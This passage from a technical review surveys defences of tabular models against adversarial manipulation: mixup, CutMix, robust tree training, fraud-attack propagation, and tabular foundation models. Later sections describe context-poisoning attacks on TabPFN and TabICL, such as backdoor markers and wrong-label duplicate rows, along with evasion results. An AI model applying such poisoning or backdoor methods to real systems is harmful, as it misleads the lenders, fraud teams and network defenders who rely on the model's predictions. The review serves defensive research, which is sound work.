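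Regression has the same problem. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and each label is the square of its input. Standard training finds this rule exactly. Mixup pulls the model away from it, because blending −1 with 1 sets a target of 1 at every point between them, including 0, where the correct value is 0. Such conflicts depend on how the data are arranged. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible classifier trained with mixup also minimises the ordinary training loss.

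The other cause is the straight-line label itself, which can leave the decision boundary too close to real rows even when no blend collides with them. GenLabel replaces this label. It first estimates p_c(x), how densely the rows of each class c occupy the area around x, and then gives the blend a label of

p_c(x̃) / (the sum of the estimates for all classes)

for each class. For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed around 0 in one class and around 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. For a blend at 0.7, mixup gives the second class a label of 0.70, while GenLabel gives it 0.90. GenLabel's labels stay nearly constant close to each class and change quickly in the middle, which is also the pattern that Chen and colleagues want from a robust model.

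Sohn and colleagues compared clean accuracy on 109 tables, using logistic regression:

| GenLabel compared with | More than 0.5 points better | Within 0.5 points | More than 0.5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 59.6% of tables | 17.4% | 23.0% |
| Standard training | 37.6% of tables | 31.2% | 31.2% |

GenLabel mostly repaired the damage mixup had done, and it was only slightly better than standard training. The choice of tables also favored GenLabel, because Sohn and colleagues kept only those on which the density estimates classified more than 95% of the training rows correctly.

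They also measured robust accuracy under FGSM and reported that GenLabel improved on mixup by about 5 to 15 points. Using a one-step attack is less of a concern here because FGSM finds the worst case for logistic regression with two classes. The bigger weakness is that the 16 tables were chosen because GenLabel did best on them, so the results don't show how often it would help.

Recent tests of mixup on tables have looked at benefits other than helping a classifier withstand an attack. In *Linearly Convergent Mixup Learning* (2025), mixup improved predictions of whether chemicals are toxic to nerve or heart cells, but the dataset contained only 24 chemicals. *Quantum-Informed Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Mixup Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Expert Systems* (2025) compared classifiers with and without mixup on 11 tables with several classes. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular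 Diffusion Model* (2025) used mixup to discourage a generator of synthetic rows from copying its training data, and copying fell by 3% to 12.5% on three tables.

### Swapping features instead of averaging them

The best evidence on tabular models under attack comes from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which adapted CutMix, a method that pastes a patch of one image into another. The tabular version builds a new row from a random half of one row's features and the remaining features of another row of the same class. It does no averaging, so each value comes from a real row, and the label stays the same. Relations between features can still break, since the new row might combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment.

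For adversarial training, they added one CutMix row for every real row in a batch and attacked half of the real rows and half of the CutMix rows. They compared CutMix with five neural networks that generate synthetic rows, across 20 combinations of dataset and classifier. They tested only on real rows, using CAA, the group's combined attack.

CutMix with adversarial training gave the highest robust accuracy in 7 of the 20 combinations, and adversarial training without added rows did so in 4. One of those 4 results means little, because the classifier, a TabNet model trained on phishing data, labelled most legitimate links as phishing. It recognised 99.4% of phishing links but was therefore only 70.0% accurate overall.

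Robust accuracy in this benchmark covers only the critical class, so it is worth looking at clean accuracy on all rows too. The table compares adversarially trained networks without and with CutMix, in percent:

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, all rows | Clean accuracy, critical class |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 93.3 → 93.3 | 95.3 → 94.4 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.1 → 90.0 | 94.1 → 85.7 |
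| Loans, RLN | 62.8 → 68.3 | 69.3 → 58.0 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 79.4 → 86.7 | 77.2 → 60.1 |

CutMix barely reduced the RLN phishing detector's clean accuracy. On the loan and intensive-care data, it raised overall accuracy but made the networks miss more defaults and deaths, which are the minority class in each dataset. With CutMix, the intensive-care network recognised 60.1% of deaths before any attack. Simonetto and colleagues found that the same type of network trained without CutMix recognised 65.1% even under attack, so CutMix made the defence worse for that network.

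## Training decision trees and boosted ensembles to withstand perturbation

Adversarial training of a neural network uses the gradient of the loss both to perturb the training rows and to update the weights. Neither step works for a decision tree, because its output is constant except for jumps at the split thresholds. The usual algorithms choose these thresholds by searching over candidate splits, and they never revise a split after choosing it.

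A developer can instead choose thresholds that are harder to exploit, or find damaging rows with a search-based attack and fit the trees again.

### Choosing a safer threshold

Suppose one feature separates two classes. Class 0 has the values 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9, and class 1 has the values 3.1, 4.0 and 5.0. An attacker can move each value by up to 0.3. A tree predicts class 0 below a threshold and class 1 above it.

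A split at 3.0 classifies all six rows correctly, but the attacker can raise 2.9 to 3.2 and lower 3.1 to 2.8, which makes both predictions wrong. A split at 2.5 always misclassifies the row at 2.9, but the attacker can't cause any more errors, because the nearest correctly classified value, 2.0, can rise only to 2.3.

Tree algorithms usually compare splits by a measure of how mixed the classes are on each side, such as the Gini impurity, 1 − p₀² − p₁², where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two classes. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by their numbers of rows, and lower is better. Robust splitting uses the highest score that an attacker could cause:

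| Split | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Gini score, clean | Gini score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Standard training therefore splits at 3.0, and robust training at 2.5. No model could classify more than five of the six rows correctly under attack, because the attacker can move both 2.9 and 3.1 to 3.0, where they would receive the same prediction. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer use this idea to derive an upper limit on any model's robust accuracy by matching rows from opposite classes.

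The better split also depends on which rows an attacker can change. If only class 1 rows can be changed, the split at 3.0 still classifies five of the six rows correctly under attack and all six without one, so there is no reason to choose a different split.

### Approximating the worst case

Only rows within ε of a threshold can cross it, but each may or may not do so. With 30 such rows there are more than a billion combinations, and the algorithm has to repeat the calculation for every candidate split.

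*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this for boosted trees by checking four cases: no row crosses, all the movable rows go left, all of them go right, or they swap sides. The algorithm keeps the worst of the four scores for each split and chooses the split whose worst score is best. In the six-row example, the swap is the true worst case, but in general the worst combination may not be one of the four.

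Chen and colleagues built this into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They scaled features to between 0 and 1 and measured the smallest L-infinity change that fooled each model, averaged over rows it had classified correctly. The table compares standard and robust training:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
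| Diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| Cod-RNA | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

These distances do not measure robust accuracy, and a few rows that are very hard to attack can raise the average. Robust training greatly reduced clean accuracy on the RNA data, perhaps because the perturbation budget of 0.2 used in training was far larger than the changes needed to fool either model.

Robust splitting also avoids a weakness in the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, who added attacked rows during boosting. Boosting never changes the trees it has already built, so only later trees learn from the attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees remain a weak point, which may explain why the method failed to improve resistance to L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks.

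### GROOT's exact score

In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) replace the four cases with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, relies on the fact that a split is least useful when both sides contain the same mixture of classes.

Suppose only fraudsters can move. A split has L₀ legitimate rows on the left and R₀ on the right. It also has L₁ frauds that must stay on the left, R₁ that must stay on the right and I₁ that can cross. The two mixtures match when the number of movable frauds on the left is

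x = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

GROOT rounds x to a whole number and limits it to between 0 and I₁. If each side has 20 legitimate rows, and 4 frauds are fixed on the left, 10 are fixed on the right and 10 can move, then x is 8. The worst case puts 12 frauds on each side, so the split no longer separates frauds from legitimate rows.

The calculation takes the same time no matter how many rows can move. GROOT also considers thresholds at the ends of the range each row's value can move within. For a value of 3.3 that can move by 0.2, it tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5.

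GROOT lets a developer set a separate perturbation limit for each feature. A feature can be immutable, only able to increase, or able to move different distances in each direction, so the limits can reflect the constraints on real attackers. The parameter ρ sets the share of movable rows that the attacker moves, and lowering it puts more weight on clean performance. For categorical features, GROOT tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups, which becomes slow when there are many categories.

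Vos and Verwer tested single trees with at most four levels of splits on 14 datasets, with ε = 0.1. Robust accuracy can be computed exactly for a single tree by checking every leaf that a perturbed row can reach. Average robust accuracy was 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for trees built with the four-case method and 77% for GROOT. All the methods had good clean accuracy. On spam email, robust accuracy rose from 34.0% with an ordinary tree to 87.4% with GROOT.

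GROOT matched the average performance of TREANT, an earlier and more elaborate method, while training about 100 times as fast. The published version, Vos and Verwer (2021), extends GROOT to random forests and reports training times of seconds to minutes.

GROOT handles only classification. Chen and colleagues' boosting method can in principle use a regression loss, but they tested it only on classification, so these results are not evidence about regression.

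### Guaranteeing a whole ensemble's prediction

A good worst-case score for each split does not guarantee that the finished ensemble will withstand an attack. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train on a bound that does give a guarantee. For each row, count a contribution as positive if it supports the correct class. The ensemble's worst score then satisfies

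worst total score ≥ worst score of tree 1 + worst score of tree 2 + …

Finding one tree's worst score only requires checking the leaves that the row can reach. If the sum of these worst scores across all trees is positive, no permitted change can reverse the prediction, but the prediction may still be safe when the sum is negative.

For example, suppose a feature value of 3.0 can move by up to 0.3 in either direction. One tree contributes 1 below 3.2 and −0.5 above it. Another contributes 1 above 2.8 and −0.8 below it. The value cannot be both above 3.2 and below 2.8, so the true worst total is 0.2 and the prediction is safe. The bound adds each tree's worst contribution as if both could occur together, which gives −1.3.

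For stumps, which are trees with a single split, Andriushchenko and Hein avoid this problem. They group all the stumps that use the same feature, find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results, which gives the exact worst case. For deeper trees they use the bound, and the algorithm prunes branches of each new tree if necessary to ensure that the tree reduces the bound on the training loss.

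The table gives clean accuracy, followed by exact robust accuracy, for boosted trees with four levels of splits:

| Training | Breast cancer, ε = 0.3 | Diabetes, ε = 0.05 | Cod-RNA, ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3% → 19.0% | 77.3% → 44.8% | 96.6% → 62.4% |
| With attacked rows added | 100% → 73.0% | 73.4% → 53.2% | 89.1% → 75.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 99.3% → 86.9% | 77.9% → 59.7% | 89.8% → 75.8% |
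| Andriushchenko and Hein | 99.3% → 93.4% | 72.7% → 64.3% | 93.1% → 78.7% |

Training on the bound gave the best robust accuracy in all three cases, and it also made the bound more accurate. On the RNA data, the bound certified 78.6% of rows as safe for the robust model, almost exactly the model's true robust accuracy. For the standard model, it certified only 52.9%, compared with a true robust accuracy of 62.4%.

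The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks. In that dataset, 500 of the 768 people tested negative, so a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would have a robust accuracy of about 65%.

*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader comparison of single trees on 18 datasets, half of them images. Average robust accuracy was 29% for ordinary trees, 65% for Chen and colleagues' method, 72% for GROOT and 75% for trees trained on Andriushchenko and Hein's bound.

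Guo and colleagues' own method reached 78%. It directly counts the training rows that can reach a wrong leaf anywhere in the tree. GROOT scores each split using only the rows that reach it, so it can miss a row that already has a route to a wrong leaf elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also prove that GROOT's score corresponds to a lower bound on the worst-case squared loss, so a low score cannot rule out a high loss.

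### Training time and checking time

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods after tuning each one for both clean and robust accuracy. They limited the larger datasets to 10,000 rows and reported medians over seven runs. The table covers card fraud and Windows malware, with training times in seconds for the final model only:

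| Method | Fraud, clean → attacked | Fraud, seconds | Malware, clean → attacked | Malware, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77% → 10% | 0.3 | 58% → 41% | 0.6 |
| Boosted trees | 76% → 3% | 2.2 | 56% → 45% | 1.9 |
| GROOT forest | 77% → 76% | 2.5 | 59% → 58% | 3.2 |
| Forest with four-case splits | 76% → 73% | 2.2 | 60% → 57% | 4.1 |
| Boosting with four-case splits | 74% → 41% | 3.1 | 59% → 46% | 14.1 |
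| Boosting with a provable bound | 78% → 78% | 2,823 | 60% → 60% | 442 |

The provable method was the most robust on both datasets, but a GROOT forest came within two points of it and trained over 1,000 times as fast on the fraud data. Robust training mattered less on German Credit and census data, where an ordinary tuned forest lost only three points and one point, respectively, under attack.

Some of the apparent robustness may come from models predicting the majority class more often. Gerlach and colleagues suspect this happened with some ordinary boosted models on the fraud data. Accuracy over all rows cannot rule it out for the other methods either. A fraud team would also need to know how many frauds each model still caught.

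Gerlach and colleagues chose the attack budget separately for each dataset, aiming to reverse about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. For the fraud dataset, this gave ε = 0.00015. But in the main comparison, that budget reversed about 87% of the ordinary forests' correct predictions, so those forests were far more fragile than the ones used to set the budget.

Exact robustness checks took 10 to 100 times as long as training for the GROOT and four-case forests, and the time required grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. Boosted models were usually quicker to check. Tuning can therefore be slow even when training is fast, because every candidate model needs a robustness check as well as a training run.

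### From altered transactions to altered features

All of these methods assume an attacker can change the model's input features directly. In payment fraud, models often use features that a fraudster cannot set directly, such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. Raising that count from 5 to 12 would require seven more transactions in those 24 hours, which would also change the features of other rows.

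Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, therefore attack the raw transaction and recalculate the features that depend on it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Change the categories and numerical values that the fraudster controls directly, such as the location.
2. Shift the time of the transaction and update the features that summarise activity over a period.
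3. Change the amount and update the totals that include it.
4. If the fraudster uses another card, reset the features that summarise the old card's history.

Some updates are exact. If a card's payments in the last hour total $1,200 and the current payment falls from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. Time shifts are harder because they change which transactions fall within each period. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, Melo and colleagues looked up the typical value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments, a separate regression model estimated the change. They dropped the features that these models estimated badly, which did not significantly reduce the fraud detector's performance.

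The budget limits the fraudster's total cost on a scale from 0 to 100, based on interviews with experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A budget of 30 therefore rules out changing the card, while a budget of 65 allows it.

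The data contained about 34 million online transactions from a payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Melo and colleagues used ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. The detector was a boosted tree model with about 250 engineered features before they removed the badly estimated ones.

The attack repeatedly tries a range of values for every changeable feature and keeps the change that lowers the fraud score most. This greedy search beat random search at almost every budget. For training, Melo and colleagues attacked 5% of the fraudulent rows and none of the legitimate ones, continued boosting until performance stopped improving, and then attacked the updated model again.

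Their main results are that adversarial training prevents a drop of about 30% in partial AUC under moderate attacks and reduces partial AUC by less than 7% when there is no attack. Partial AUC here is the average share of frauds caught as the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 1%, the range in which fraud teams usually work. The undefended model scored 0.42, and random guessing would score about 0.005.

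The percentages appear to be relative, because Melo and colleagues describe a fall of 0.005 on the validation data as 1.0%. A 30% drop would lower the undefended model's score from 0.42 to about 0.29. Adversarial training lowered the clean score on the test data by 4% to 7%, which would leave it at about 0.39 to 0.40.

The 30% is the undefended model's loss, and the trained models may also have lost something. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than random guessing, while the trained models were much more resistant. A model trained with a budget of 30 did better against small attacks than models trained with larger budgets. Training with a budget of 82 instead of 65 brought little benefit, partly because both budgets allow a change of card.

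The test attacks used the same costs, estimated features and types of change as the training attacks. Melo and colleagues did not test the model on a real change in fraudsters' behaviour, but suggest doing so in future work.

### Retraining on attacked rows, and the comparison with networks

The most recent results come from a simpler defence. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* generates altered copies of rows with Square Attack, a random search that keeps a change if it increases the model's error. It adds altered copies equal to 25% of the training set and retrains the model. The study measures robustness as accuracy averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

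On phishing data, this average rose from 37.2% to 75.5% for boosted trees, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. On network-intrusion data, boosted trees gained 7.5 points. A random forest's average rose from 18.4% to 34.0% on the intrusion data, but the forest still classified only 7% of rows correctly at the largest budget. On the phishing data, retraining reduced the forest's average from 76.9% to 72.0%. All the attacked training rows used a budget of 0.3, and a smaller one might have suited a model that was already fairly robust.

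Part of the phishing gain may come from resisting inputs that cannot occur. The study describes the 48 features as having two or three possible values each. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so a shift of 0.3 can only produce a value that no real page has. Such a shift can still change a tree's prediction if a threshold lies close to a real value, and retraining can move that threshold without making the detector better at resisting real phishing pages.

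The same study gives some evidence on whether trees are more fragile than networks. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by the average under attack, for undefended models:

| Data | Neural network, FGSM | Random forest, Square Attack | Boosted trees, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 85.7% → 61.0% | 97.7% → 79.3% | 98.1% → 36.2% |
| Network intrusion | 77.4% → 69.2% | 96.4% → 18.4% | 97.4% → 29.9% |

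Boosted trees were more fragile than the network on both datasets, despite their much higher clean accuracy. The random forest was the most robust model on one dataset and the least robust on the other. Because the network and the trees faced different attacks, the size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate run, a stronger gradient attack lowered the network's average on the intrusion data to 67.4%, still far above either tree model.

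Robust training can change how boosted trees rank against neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein compared their boosted trees with networks trained for provable robustness on images, where more results for such networks were available. The trees had a guaranteed accuracy of 76.8% on pictures of clothing, compared with 69.3% for the best network listed. The best listed networks were ahead by 4.4 percentage points on handwritten digits and 6.7 on small colour photographs.

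## Protecting pretrained models that read the training table at prediction time

Developers pretrain tabular foundation models once, mostly on synthetic tables, and users supply labelled rows as context at prediction time. A defender can therefore try to make such a model more robust by changing the context instead of the weights. Attackers can target the context as well as the row that needs a prediction.

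### How the context produces a prediction

Most robustness studies of these models test TabPFN or TabICL. Both turn each row into a list of numbers, include the labels of the context rows, and use attention to compare rows. *TabPFN-3* describes a classifier of the same name whose last step is a weighted vote. The classifier weights every context row by its learned similarity to the new row, makes the weights sum to 1, and adds up the weights for each label.

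Suppose the context contains four past borrowers, and a new applicant understates their debt ratio:

| Past borrower | Outcome | Weight, honest application | Weight, altered application |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Default | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B | Default | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | Repaid | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| D | Repaid | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The predicted probability of default falls from 0.70 to 0.45 because the altered application looks more like those of borrowers who repaid. Someone who can edit the lender's records could instead change borrower A's outcome to "repaid". This would lower the honest applicant's probability to 0.25, even if the weights stayed the same.

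Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the older TabPFNv2 also behaves much like a weighted vote. When they forced one late layer to weight all context rows equally, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common class. TabICLv2 works more like a comparison with class averages. Assigning each new row to the class with the nearest average representation gave 85.4% accuracy, against 86.4% for the full model.

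### Attacks on the new row

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL on Lending Club loans, phishing links and intensive-care data. Each model had a context of at most 10,000 rows, which the attacker could see but not change. The attacks were CAPGD and CAA, which obey the feature constraints, with a budget of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the critical class, in percent, before and after CAA:

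| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| Boosted trees | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG network | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. This is true in comparison with STG, the most robust model tested, but the foundation models were about as robust as boosted trees.

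The phishing results probably still overstate robustness. The main experiment ran the evolutionary part of CAA for 100 generations, but both foundation models' accuracy more than halved when it ran for 200 generations instead of 50. Testing with CAPGD alone would have been badly misleading, because TabICL still had 82.9% accuracy on phishing links under that attack.

Keeping the model and its context secret offers limited protection. Loan applications altered to attack VIME, an ordinary neural network, reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack on TabPFNv2 did. An attacker who ran TabPFNv2 with a different sample of loans as context reduced accuracy only to 32.6%.

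### Placing attacked rows in the context

Djilani and colleagues' defence, adversarial in-context learning, changes the context and leaves the weights alone:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack rows in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Replace those rows with their attacked versions, keeping the true labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then reshuffle and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

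Each attack starts from the original row, so repeated rounds never move a row beyond the defence budget of 0.3. The model then uses the finished context for all later predictions. In the loan example, the context might include past defaulters with understated debt ratios, still labelled as defaults. An applicant who understates their debt ratio would resemble them, which should move the prediction back towards default.

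The stated goal is to find the context with the lowest worst-case loss. The procedure pursues this indirectly, by inserting rows that currently fool the model and relying on the model to learn from them.

For comparison, Djilani and colleagues also applied weight-based adversarial training. They used the same five-part split but updated the weights and kept the original context. Both defences in the table used CAA to generate the attacked rows. The middle columns show critical-class accuracy under CAA, and the last shows clean accuracy on all rows, in percent:

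| Data and model | Undefended | Adversarial weights | Adversarial context | Clean, undefended → adversarial context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 68.1 → 68.0 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 | 96.4 → 95.3 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 | 96.4 → 95.7 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 | 85.8 → 85.4 |
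| Intensive care, TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 83.6 → 81.5 |

The adversarial context gave large gains in every case and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of the intensive-care models, because 91.4% of patients survived and a model that always predicted survival would be more accurate than all of them. With the adversarial context, TabICL still correctly predicted about 76% of deaths, but its false alarms per correctly predicted death rose from about 2.1 to 2.4.

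Updating the weights helped much less. The learning rate was one millionth, which may have been too low to change the model much, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a better version of weight-based training would help more.

The attack used to build the context matters a great deal. With a context built from CAPGD rows, TabPFNv2 recognised 94.7% of phishing links under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, barely more than without a defence. A developer who tested the defended model with CAPGD alone would greatly overestimate its robustness.

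Some adversarially trained neural networks still did better than the foundation models. TabTransformer reached 69.9% under CAA on the loans, and STG reached 89.8% on phishing links. However, adversarial training failed for some networks, while the adversarial context helped both foundation models on all three datasets.

### Harder synthetic tables are a different defence

The word "adversarial" has another meaning in work on pretraining. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) look for kinds of synthetic dataset that a foundation model performs poorly on, then train it further on those. Their adversary chooses dataset properties, such as the number of features or the share that are categorical, rather than perturbing test rows.

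The method measures how far the foundation model's loss exceeds that of the best conventional model, such as a random forest or boosted trees. Choosing datasets by the foundation model's loss alone would favour those with random labels, which no model could predict. If the foundation model's loss is 0.60 on one kind of dataset and the best conventional model's is 0.58, the gap is 0.02. If the losses on another kind are 0.45 and 0.30, the gap is 0.15, so the second kind offers more room for improvement even though the foundation model's loss is lower.

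The follow-up, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*, also keeps the synthetic data close to real tables from a chosen domain, such as healthcare. It compares real and synthetic datasets by summary statistics and gives each setting i of the data generator a reference frequency pᵢ. Training then draws setting i with a probability proportional to

pᵢ × exp(η × gapᵢ).

A larger η puts more emphasis on the difficult settings. With equal reference frequencies and η = 10, the two kinds of dataset above would make up 21% and 79% of the training data. Training alternates between measuring the gaps and updating the weights.

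Peroni and colleagues tested the method on several collections of real classification datasets, using fewer than 100,000 extra synthetic datasets for training. The table shows TabPFNv2's mean ROC AUC on unaltered rows:

| Benchmark | Original model | After RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPertNet, 70 datasets | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| TabArena, 21 datasets | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| PMLB, 91 datasets | 0.909 | 0.912 |

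The headline gains look larger because they use a normalised score, which assigns 0 to the worst model on each dataset and 1 to the best. On TabPertNet, that score rose from 0.731 to 0.849. Choosing difficult data and matching the domain each helped on their own, and combining them usually worked best. On foreign-exchange data, the method did not improve results until Peroni and colleagues added a generator that could produce patterns over time.

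These results support using RAD-TFM to improve ordinary predictions across different kinds of table. They include no figures for robust accuracy, so a lender or fraud team could not use them as evidence that the model resists altered applications or transactions.

### When the attacker can change the context

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, separate attacks that poison the context from evasion, which changes only the row to be predicted. They also classify attacks by whether the labels remain correct and whether the rows look like real data. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network-intrusion datasets, with 2,000 labelled rows per run. The results for the context attacks on one dataset, CIC-IDS2017, were:

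| Attack | What the attacker does | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 20% | Relabels malicious rows as harmless | 98.9% clean accuracy | 88.2% clean accuracy |
| Backdoor, 0.5% | Adds a marker to some rows and labels them harmless | 95.9% of marked attacks pass | 99.7% of marked attacks pass |
| Selection, 20% | Chooses genuine rows close to the opposite class | 99.6% clean accuracy | 99.7% clean accuracy |

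The backdoor needed only ten altered rows. In its main version, the marker set some standardised features to 10, which is extreme enough that a simple range check might catch it. Clean accuracy would not reveal the attack, because it stayed above 99% even when a fifth of the context carried the marker.

Selecting genuine, correctly labelled rows had no systematic effect. Nassiri and colleagues tried only one selection rule, on datasets that all three models already classified almost perfectly, so a different rule or a harder task could give another result.

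None of the marked attacks succeeded against XGBoost, which Nassiri and colleagues had trained on clean rows. This control confirms that the poisoned context caused the other models' errors, but it does not show that boosted trees would resist the attacks if they were trained on the same poisoned data.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, made that comparison with a simpler attack. The attacker chooses a row whose prediction they want to change, then replaces a random context row with an exact copy of it, but with the wrong label. Across 30 binary datasets with contexts of at most 2,400 rows, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect, which confirms that the wrong label caused the reversals.

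Training on the same poisoned rows also made a random forest almost always get the target wrong, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, failed about as often as the foundation models. Only logistic regression was hard to fool. The main difference is that a false row affects a foundation model as soon as it enters a live context, without any retraining, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

Testing on other rows would miss this attack too, because performance on them hardly changed. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the source table, recording which context rows each prediction used, and checking the context before predicting. Searching for duplicates of the new row would catch exact copies, but an attacker might avoid detection by altering the copies slightly.

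Djilani and colleagues assumed an honest context throughout, so their defence offers no evidence of protection against poisoning.

### Deliberate attacks and ordinary disturbance

Nassiri and colleagues' evasion test compares adversarial changes with random noise of the same maximum size. They trained a neural network to imitate each model, attacked the imitation, and tried the altered rows on the original model. The attack could change any feature by up to ε standard deviations. It did not enforce network protocol rules or relations between features, so real network traffic may not be able to produce the altered rows. For this reason, they describe the results as "model-space vulnerability".

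On CIC-IDS2017 with ε = 0.2, the attack reversed TabPFN-2.5's predictions 38 percentage points more often than random noise did. For TabICL, the difference was 35 points at ε = 0.05 but only 0.6 points at ε = 0.5. The small difference at ε = 0.5 suggests that TabICL is sensitive to perturbations of that size in general, rather than only to those found by a careful search.

Noise in the context can be much less harmful than noise in the new row. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN on synthetic tables in which only two features determined the label. ROC AUC stayed high when random columns brought the total to 512 features, when up to 128 columns were correlated with the useful ones, and when up to 35% of the labels were randomly flipped.

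Random label errors occur in both directions and are spread across the table, so the correct labels around a new row can outweigh them. Alparslan's attack instead places a single wrong label where it has the most influence. Hu and Ghelichi tested only TabPFN, and only on synthetic data, so their results cannot show whether it handles messy data better than boosted trees do.

Biloš and colleagues did compare it with XGBoost, on 49 classification datasets. They refitted XGBoost to each altered context, so both models had the same information. The table shows accuracy in percent and TabPFNv2's lead in points, with a 95% interval:

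| Condition | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.4 | 82.8 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.7) |
| Extra rows of random values | 84.5 | 82.1 | 2.4 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| Wrong labels on the most central rows | 82.8 | 78.2 | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.6) |
| Mislabelled row at a class centre | 85.5 | 82.7 | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.8) |
| Wrong labels near the class boundary | 84.3 | 81.9 | 2.4 (0.9 to 4.4) |
| Cube-root distortion | 84.8 | 82.8 | 2.0 (0.3 to 4.1) |
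| Soft exponential distortion | 81.0 | 79.6 | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.5) |
| Values replaced by ranks | 75.6 | 73.7 | 2.0 (−1.4 to 5.1) |
| Main patterns shrunk, minor ones magnified | 79.6 | 75.8 | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) |

TabPFNv2 had the higher mean accuracy in all nine conditions, although the interval for ranks includes zero. Much of this lead was already present on clean data, and the lead was smaller in five of the eight altered conditions, so the table does not show that TabPFNv2 is generally less sensitive to disturbance.

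Random rows and distorted scales resemble ordinary data problems, while the wrong labels were deliberately placed on central rows because those rows are influential. The rank result is odd for XGBoost. Trees use only the order of values, so XGBoost should lose almost nothing if the context and the new rows go through the same conversion. The conversion may have put them on different scales, a mistake that could also happen in a real data pipeline.

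## Checking that a robustness gain is real

A model can score well under attack because it withstands manipulation, because the attack is too weak, or because the alterations reveal the rows' labels. The Lending Club study by Niewzwaag and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations because it covers every combination of training and test attack, and some of its scores are implausibly high.

### Scores that are better under attack

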